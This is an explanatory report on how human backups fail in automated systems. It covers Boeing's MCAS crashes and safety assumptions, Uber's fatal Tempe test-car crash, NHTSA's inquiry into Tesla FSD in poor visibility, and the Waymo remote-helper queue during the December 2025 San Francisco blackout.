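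The Ethiopian pilots faced a larger sensor error. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. NTSB investigators concluded that the left sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. After two MCAS activations, the pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But they had not first fully reversed MCAS's nose-down trim. The switches also disconnect the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the trim motor back on. MCAS ran again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

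Investigators disagree about how much of this to attribute to the crew. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB as arguing that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. The NTSB also called the Ethiopian investigators' finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, since Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months earlier. Aviation Week also reported that regulators had required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training. The Ethiopian crew apparently identified the right switches but did not carry out the full sequence of trimming first, switching off and leaving the switches off. Written instructions are poor preparation for doing this at low altitude with the stick shaker active.

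### How the safety assessment counted on the pilot

To certify an aircraft, a manufacturer lists the ways in which each function could fail and rates every failure by its effect. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be. KNKT gives these definitions and limits:

| Hazard class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or higher crew workload | 1 in 100,000 |
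| Hazardous | Workload or distress so great that the crew may not do its tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Continued safe flight and landing impossible | 1 in a billion |

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", so it did not have to produce a fault tree, an analysis that traces a dangerous event back to the failures that could cause it. The rating also allowed the design to depend on one sensor, whereas a "hazardous" rating would generally have meant two sensors.

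The rating in turn depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists what Boeing assumed, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and, if the movement continued, carry out the memorised procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which includes using the cutout switches. KNKT adds that Boeing expected a response within three seconds.

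Boeing's reasoning was circular. It rated the failure as moderate because it expected a pilot to correct it, then used that rating to justify a design in which a single bad sensor could force the pilot to make that correction.

Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so the pilots did not face an active stick shaker or conflicting displays. KNKT is inconsistent on whether the tests covered the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. It writes in one passage that Boeing evaluated this movement at low speed and rated it minor, and in another that the tests never reached that limit. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations but decided that these would be no worse than a single one, because the pilot would trim out each one.

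The three-second assumption held up well for the pilots' first movement of the controls. The Lion Air captain pulled back less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. But he was reacting to the force on the column, and he did not use electric trim until MCAS had run for ten seconds. In the second activation he took eight seconds to trim. The previous night's crew also reacted within two to three seconds, but then needed more than three and a half minutes to work out what to do. A reaction time includes noticing that something is wrong, but not finding the cause or choosing a response.

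The pilots also had good reasons not to recognise a runaway stabiliser. In a typical runaway, the stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS stopped by itself and whenever the pilots trimmed, and then did nothing for five seconds. Another automatic system, Speed Trim, moves the stabiliser in manual flight, so some movement would have looked normal. The trim wheel beside the pilots turns audibly when the stabiliser moves, but the stick shaker may have drowned it out.

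The NTSB found that on all three flights the pilots responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. Three flights is a small sample, but the shortcomings of individual pilots do not easily explain this pattern, and the assessment had to hold for ordinary crews. There is still a case against the crews, because keeping an aircraft in trim is a basic skill and the Lion Air captain reversed MCAS's inputs more than 20 times. KNKT also criticises the two Lion Air pilots' coordination at length, and earlier check flights had identified weaknesses in both.

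The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describing a gap between the assumptions and what the crews did. The NTSB based its report on the preliminary accident findings, but KNKT's final report a month later reached much the same conclusion about Lion Air.

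### What Boeing left out of the manuals

In March 2016, the month it decided to expand MCAS, Boeing proposed removing the function from the pilots' manual and from the list of differences between the MAX and the previous model. Federal rules keep information out of the manual if it isn't directly related to airworthiness or under the crew's control. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, where pilots would not normally encounter it, and believed that existing procedures covered its failures. The FAA agreed, though nobody recorded the reasons in the minutes. The discussions did not cover a failure like the one on flight 610.

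Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff about the higher limit and updated one system description, but did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser. KNKT thinks the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change.

The FAA also commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel with members from NASA and several countries' aviation authorities. The panel delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that October. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the panel found that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators, and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had done much of the certification work, and according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*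 (2019), the panel found that some of them had faced "undue pressures".

A missing alert made the problem worse. On the previous 737 model, the message AOA DISAGREE appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. Boeing intended the MAX to have it too, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air's lacked. Pilots trained on the older model could reasonably have taken no message to mean that the sensors agreed.

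The alert might have been most useful on the ground. If it had appeared the night before, it would have pointed the maintenance staff in Jakarta directly to the sensor. In the air, it would have shown the crew that their confusing alerts had a common source, but not that the same sensor was driving the stabiliser. There was also no procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading. To work out from the alert that they should use the cutout switches, the pilots would have needed to know that MCAS existed.

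### How reliable the pilot would have to be

If a sensor failure leads to a crash only when the pilot fails to recover, then

P(crash) = P(sensor fails) × P(pilot fails to recover, given that the sensor has failed)

Assume that the sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and that a crash must be no more likely than one in a billion per hour. The pilot may then fail to recover at most

0.000000001 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.0001

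or once in 10,000 sensor failures.

The real sensors were probably more reliable than that. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. Each aircraft had two sensors, so one failure amounts to about one per million sensor hours. KNKT also cites Boeing's count of 25 stick shaker activations, mostly from sensor faults, in more than 240 million hours on all 737s over 17 years, or about one per 10 million hours.

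| Sensor failure rate | Most often the pilot may fail to recover |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million hours (MAX fleet before the first crash) | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 1 in 10 million hours (all 737s over 17 years) | About 1 in 100 |

Two of the three crews known to have faced the fault did not recover. If the true chance of failure were 1 in 100, the odds of at least two failures in three attempts would be about 3 in 10,000. If it were 1 in 10,000, they would be about 3 in 100 million. These odds are rough, since two of the flights used the same aircraft and investigators studied all three because of the crashes. Even so, if the true chance of failure was that low, bad luck is not a convincing explanation for two failures in three attempts.

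Certification did not require a figure, such as 1 in 10,000, for the probability of pilot error. KNKT notes that the probability analysis leaves out human error, even where the crew is relied on to deal with a failure. In effect, the analysis assumed a pilot failure rate of zero. A joint FAA-industry study had pointed out the problem in 2002. It found no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and judged the existing qualitative methods not "very satisfactory". By 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but certification still did not require them.

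A general error rate for pilots would not show whether they were an adequate backup, because the sensor that set off MCAS also set off the stick shaker and the false displays that made MCAS hard to recognise. Boeing's simulator tests measured how well pilots handled a moving stabiliser when nothing else was wrong.

### The redesign and the remaining criticism

The FAA first responded nine days after the Lion Air crash, with an emergency order that added the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading to the runaway stabiliser procedure. It told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The order gave pilots a written explanation and remedy, but the Ethiopian crash showed that these were not enough. The worldwide grounding that followed lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*.

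The FAA (2022) identified three safety problems with the original MCAS: it relied on a single sensor, it repeated its commands after each reset, and it could move the stabiliser too far. Boeing announced changes to address each problem. MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can override with the control column. Boeing also revised the manuals and the training.

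On the assumed figures, the chance that both sensors fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, provided the failures are independent. That would meet the one-in-a-billion target without relying on the pilot. MCAS would have to stay off when the sensors disagree, which is acceptable because a 737 MAX can fly without it. The Lion Air crew on the night before the crash did so, with the stabiliser motor switched off. An aircraft that loses its airspeed readings has no comparable fallback. For MCAS, software that compared the two sensors could have handled most of what Boeing had assigned to the pilots.

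The other two changes cover the case in which something makes both sensors give false readings at once. The pilot is then the backup again, but the job is much easier because holding the column back is enough. The Lion Air captain did that within two seconds without knowing the cause.

The FAA appointed a Technical Advisory Board of independent specialists in safety, aircraft systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). But the NTSB's main criticism always extended beyond MCAS. The NTSB acknowledged that Boeing's software update added layers of protection, but objected that the FAA was still using the same assessment process for other aircraft. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included rechecking every US airliner design that assumes an immediate and correct pilot response, and developing methods to test such assumptions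 during certification. KNKT likewise asked the FAA to work with other regulators on validating such assumptions.

The NTSB also wanted cockpits to show pilots which action comes first when several alerts sound together. The three changes to MCAS do not address this, since one bad sensor can still shake the captain's control column and distort his airspeed reading. The NTSB compared the problem to Air France 447. After that crash, the BEA asked the European regulator to study a dedicated warning to help crews understand such failures. That recommendation was closed by February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian crash, and the regulator's response was rated "partially adequate".

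## Uber in Tempe: a lone supervisor of a self-driving car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The operator at the wheel was on the loop and could take over at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating. She had only one car to watch, unlike the remote helpers who serve a fleet of robotaxis. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and its cameras, including one that faced the operator.

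Uber relied on its operator to handle any emergency its software could not, much as Boeing had relied on pilots to respond to an MCAS failure within three seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, but this operator was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show.

### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and used the class to predict where the object would go.

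| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle: first still, then moving along the lane to the car's left | Looking down |
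| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle: first still, then moving along the left lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second block on braking begins | Looking down |
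| About 1 | Braking still blocked | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The block ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator steers | Turns the wheel to the left |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors worked, and the system reported no fault during the trip. It failed because whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated the object as new. The software predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would travel along that lane. Neither prediction put the pedestrian in the car's path, although she was walking across the road the whole time. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which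 it never did here.

Uber had added the one-second block because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The car did not tell the operator when the second began. If a crash was still avoidable afterward, the car braked up to a set limit. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce a crash's severity.

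Removing the block alone would not have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the block began. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so even if the car had started braking at that moment, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

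### What an attentive operator could have done

The operator had a clear line of sight from the moment the radar first detected the pedestrian, but the car was then coming out of a curve, where drivers tend to watch their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds and about 74 metres before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight.

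This estimate is cautious, because it subtracts the whole 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, as if the car kept its full speed while braking. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v² ÷ 2a

where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At about 20 metres a second, with the 9 metres per second squared that police measured as possible on that road, the car needs about 22 metres. That leaves 52 metres, or roughly two and a half seconds, before the last moment to brake.

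An operator who sees someone in the road has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself, while a driver can just brake. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. The tablet beside the wheel showed the operator the route and the car's movement, but not that the software kept changing its classification. Any time she spent waiting to see what the car would do would have come out of the same two to four seconds.

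### Why people stop watching

The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during the first lap of the route. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited does not explain this, because she was looking down before the car left Uber's site.

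The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it rarely fails. Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation, and the NTSB also cites its own investigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, and they become more complacent on complex tasks than on simple ones.

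Experience can mislead an operator about whether it is safe to look away. The operator in Tempe had completed the 11-mile route 73 times with the system driving, or about 800 miles. Assuming the system made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, she would have had a 92% chance of never having encountered one. Looking away would have seemed safe on almost every trip. A person steering by hand who looks away learns within seconds that it is unsafe, because the car drifts.

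But the operator was more than complacent, because she streamed a television show through her entire shift on the road. She had placed the phone in the console about 15 minutes before she set off, and under Uber's rules she could be fired for using a phone at the wheel. The NTSB gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also lists the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's light oversight of testing.

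The case against Uber is that it could have foreseen her behaviour. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It checked recordings infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the rest.

### The backups that Uber took away

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then moved the note-taking to a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. She also no longer had a colleague who might have shouted a warning or objected to her using her phone.

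If a second person had also looked away 34% of the time, independently of the first, both would have been looking away at once only about 12% of the time. The actual benefit of a second person could have been smaller, since people may put in less effort when they know someone else is checking, or larger, since few people would stream a show beside a co-worker.

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. Unlike Volvo's system, it would not brake to soften a crash.

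Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with slightly different walking speeds and angles. The car's warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and it braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, and the test car was travelling slightly above the 43 mph at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. Better evidence comes from Thatcham Research, a British test centre, which repeated the crash on a closed course at the same speed, using the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

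Volvo's system was the kind of diverse channel that Air France 447 lacked for airspeed. It had its own sensors and software, so a flaw in how Uber's software tracked objects would not have affected it. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had resolved the technical conflict between the two systems by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking command took priority.

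The third missing backup was a check on the operator's attention. A camera recorded her continuously, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever watched hers. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert the operator in the driver's seat and send a report to a supervisor when that operator looks away for several seconds. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

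### How much warning a driver needs

Uber's system could alert the operator to take over, and it did so on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, when it sounded an alert that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later and switched the system back on ten seconds after that. This was only one response, and no collision was imminent, but it shows that a sound could bring her back to the task.

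If a driver responds by braking, a warning has to arrive early enough to cover both the response and the stop:

warning needed = response time + v ÷ 2a

The second term is the stopping distance expressed as seconds of travel at the original speed. At 44 mph with hard braking, it is about 1.1 seconds, so an operator who needs three seconds to respond needs a warning about four seconds before impact. Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's warning, at 2.5 seconds in the simulations, would have left about 1.4 seconds to respond, which is why the automatic braking that backed it up mattered. The second term rises to 1.6 seconds at 65 mph, and it is longer for ordinary drivers, who brake less hard than police testers.

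Adding a reason to the request takes up some of this time. The displays that helped drivers in Wang and colleagues' simulator avoided this delay because they were visible before the hazard appeared and drivers had no request to read. A message such as "unrecognised object ahead" would have helped the Tempe operator little in the last second, but a box that kept changing its label might have warned her earlier, if she had been looking.

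An explanation can be more useful when the problem develops slowly. Fog, dust or low sun may impair a car's sensors well before anything appears in its path, which leaves time to tell the driver what is wrong. US regulators are now investigating whether Tesla's cars give drivers this information.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary roads while the driver watches and remains responsible. This makes it a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of 0 to 5. Uber gave its operators at least three weeks of training to do the same job as Tesla's drivers.

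The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began examining FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002). This stage assesses whether FSD can detect that its performance has degraded and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). It covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

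NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, did not warn the driver until just before the crash, or both. Tesla's records contained more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

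Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. This creates a common-cause problem, because glare or fog can affect several cameras at once, and the car's only evidence of how well it can see comes from those same images. The human backup is not fully independent either, since the driver is looking through the same fog. The papers Tesla gave NHTSA, the regulator, include one titled "Radar Saves Us". In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA calls this document particularly relevant and asks for everything related to it.

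The letter also covers Tesla's 2024 change to its "FSD Degraded" alert, when the company switched the colour from red to yellow and removed the chime. The Tempe operator's three-second response suggests that the chime is the part of the alert most likely to reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. Tesla may have had a good reason for removing it, such as too many false alarms, and NHTSA asks for the reason and any testing behind the change. It also asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and then disengage, which would show how much warning drivers get. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026.

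An engineering analysis investigates an alleged defect but does not establish that one exists. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would also require knowing how far people drove with FSD in poor visibility. The count may be too low, because NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

### The Fairfield crash and Tesla's reply

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into closed lanes on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?* (2026) reports, citing the California Highway Patrol, that flares and cones marked the closure and several emergency vehicles had their lights flashing.

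The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. When Digital Trends reported on the crash, investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was in use, although the car's data logs could be used to check. Headlines such as NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026) present it as fact, but the Highway Patrol wrote only that the driver "claimed" it, in a post the article reproduces. The driver also had a possible motive to blame the car.

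Tesla's general position is that FSD handles most of the driving but requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. Tesla also says in a footnote on its website that FSD does not make the car autonomous. After the Fairfield crash, the Highway Patrol likewise told drivers that they are responsible for what their vehicles do.

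Tesla's publicity has undercut this message. NHTSA lists 15 statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a user asked whether he could text while using it, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video in which a driver made espresso and leaned his seat back with FSD engaged. A driver whose car has worked well for months is unlikely to give a footnote more weight than this publicity.

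Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks their face and eyes. This goes further than Uber's camera in 2018, which recorded the operator without alerting anyone. But according to Tesla's owner's manual, as cited by Digital Trends, the monitoring does not work when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 somebody filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep, at about 100 km/h in British Columbia. Other reports describe owners fooling the camera with dolls' heads. These incidents show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often. If the Fairfield driver's account is true, the monitoring either missed that he was asleep or failed to respond in time.

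In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million US vehicles because the controls on Autopilot, its older and simpler system, did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, adding more prominent alerts and suspending Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

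Even if the driver is legally responsible, the car has to give a usable warning. A sleeping driver can do nothing until something wakes him, so the car needs driver monitoring that works at night. An attentive driver in fog may not realise that the cameras have stopped detecting the car ahead, so he needs an early and accurate alert about visibility. NHTSA says that in the nine crashes under investigation, drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

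Outsiders have few ways to check how often this happens. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three further deadly crashes in which the records listed one of the two systems as engaged. The engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about each crash.

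## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: remote helpers for a whole fleet at once

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, runs cars without drivers. When the software can't determine with confidence what to do, the car can send a question to a remote helper. Helpers answer one question at a time, from any car in the fleet. About 70 are on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), whereas the Uber operator in Tempe had one car to watch. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of Waymo's cars to send requests for help at once, and some waited in the middle of junctions for a reply.

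### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, stopping and then taking turns. Waymo's cars follow the same rule, but the software sometimes also sent a helper a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from three days later, describes this check as a precaution from the early days of the service.

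The fullest account is Waymo's January filing to the state's utilities commission. Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most of the city.

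City officials struggled to reach the company that evening. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, quotes the text messages that Mayor Daniel Lurie sent to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. In the first, at 5:46 p.m., he told her that a Waymo was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. At 8:24 p.m. she replied that all the locations he had listed were clear, and that her teams had cleared them before 7 p.m. but failed to tell him.

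Counts of the stopped cars differ widely. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes some cars held up by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, on a hearing in March 2026, gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions awaiting instructions. Four per cent of 1,593 is just under 64, so the 63 may be the cars that somebody had to move by hand. If so, the figure leaves out every car that blocked a junction for several minutes and then drove off by itself, and it may include some that had parked harmlessly.

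Accounts also differ on the phone network. CBS News reports that 5G service failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. In its blog post and filing, Waymo mentions no lost connection and blames the volume of requests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised the possibility of a communications failure in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, but labelled it speculation. A complete loss of contact is hard to reconcile with a backlog, because requests must arrive before they can pile up, but patchy coverage could have made the delays worse.

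### What the helper sees and what the car asks

In remote assistance, the software keeps driving and a person supplies information or advice, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes over a video link. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones and sends a helper a question about which lane they are meant to close. The helper sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the recording. The helper can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it. The software checks the suggestion against current sensor data and can reject it.

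Remote help can include some remote driving. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote staff and published the letters. In them, Waymo describes a tool that lets a helper move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

Waymo stresses that its software is in control at all times. The software does always steer and brake, but a car that waits at a junction for a reply depends on a remote helper to get moving again. The helper is in the loop for that one decision, but Waymo's helpers do not monitor cars between requests, so nobody is on the loop. A helper therefore had no routine way to notice that a car further down the queue was blocking a fire truck.

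The display probably gave each helper enough to answer the question on the screen, since a dark signal is easy to see on camera. But someone at Waymo also needed to know that hundreds of these questions had the same cause. After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, which suggests that staff previously had to spot such surges themselves.

A human answer also doesn't guarantee a safe decision. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a helper gave the car incorrect information. The software's check on the advice did not prevent the mistake.

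### How a queue builds

Waymo has not published the number of requests it received that evening, but assumed figures show how delays build up. Suppose that each of the 70 helpers needs two minutes to deal with a request. Together they can clear

70 ÷ 2 = 35 requests a minute

If 20 requests arrive each minute, an average of 40 helpers are busy and the rest are free. If the rate rises to 50 a minute, all 70 are busy and the queue grows by

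50 − 35 = 15 requests a minute

After ten minutes, 150 cars are waiting. A car that sends a request at that point waits

150 ÷ 35 ≈ 4.3 minutes

before a helper even looks at it. If demand then falls back to 20 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another ten minutes. The senator's office and Waymo have argued over the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper, which for the staff in the Philippines is about a quarter of a second. The wait in this example is about a thousand times longer.

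Two minutes per request is a pessimistic assumption for a normal day. Waymo told the senator's office that a car receives its answer within seconds on average, and that the software usually resolves its own question before the answer arrives. At 20 seconds per request, 70 helpers could handle 210 requests a minute. Waymo reported in its blog post that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all those crossings happened in the six hours before the suspension, they would have averaged about 20 a minute, and one 20-second question per crossing would have occupied about seven helpers.

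A general staff shortage is therefore not a sufficient explanation. The requests may have bunched up after 5 p.m., or taken much longer to answer in chaotic traffic. Waymo also assigns each request only to helpers certified for that type, so fewer than 70 people may have been able to answer. The 7,000 also leaves out cars that requested help but did not get across, and cars that requested it for something else, such as a blocked lane.

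Smith points to another possible cause: poor sorting and assignment of requests once they exceed the helpers' capacity. He noticed in images from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. If helpers answer requests strictly in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until they have helped the one in front of it. The stuck cars hold up more traffic, which leads to new requests.

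### Why staffing for ordinary days fails

A shared pool of helpers works well when the cars need help for unrelated reasons. One car meets a badly parked van while another meets an odd set of cones, and the random highs and lows largely cancel out. If requests are independent and arrive at an average rate of λ a minute, the chance of exactly k requests in a given minute follows the Poisson formula:

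P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

With λ at 20, about one minute in 1,200 has more than 35 requests, and a minute with 50 or more comes about once in 150 years. A manager who planned from these figures would think 70 helpers were more than enough.

The formula doesn't work in a blackout, because the requests are no longer independent. If 300 cars in the dark area each send one extra request every ten minutes, they add 30 requests a minute, which would raise the total from 20 to 50. Air France 447 also had failures with a shared cause, when ice blocked its speed sensors together. Operating in more cities smooths out unrelated requests, but not requests that share a cause. It may also spread the delay, since a car in Phoenix that relies on the same helpers would have to wait behind the cars in San Francisco.

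Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its letter to the senator's office that it guards against this by tracking how busy its helpers are and, if necessary, bringing in more of them or reducing the number of robotaxis available. Waymo could also reduce demand on its helpers by withdrawing cars, but it did not suspend service until 55 minutes after the surge began. It had begun calling some cars back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power.

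### When stopping does harm

For a single car at a dark junction, waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution. The passengers are safe and whoever is behind is only briefly delayed, while a wrong decision to go could kill someone. But the delay grows with the number of cars that stop, and it affects people who never chose to ride in them. Dozens of stationary cars can block a route that fire engines need.

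Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders had to move by hand that day. An incident in Austin in early 2026 suggests how long that takes. A Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, and a police officer went to move it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving. The company said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The delay was short, but it took an officer away from a shooting, and in a blackout first responders might have to move cars at many junctions.

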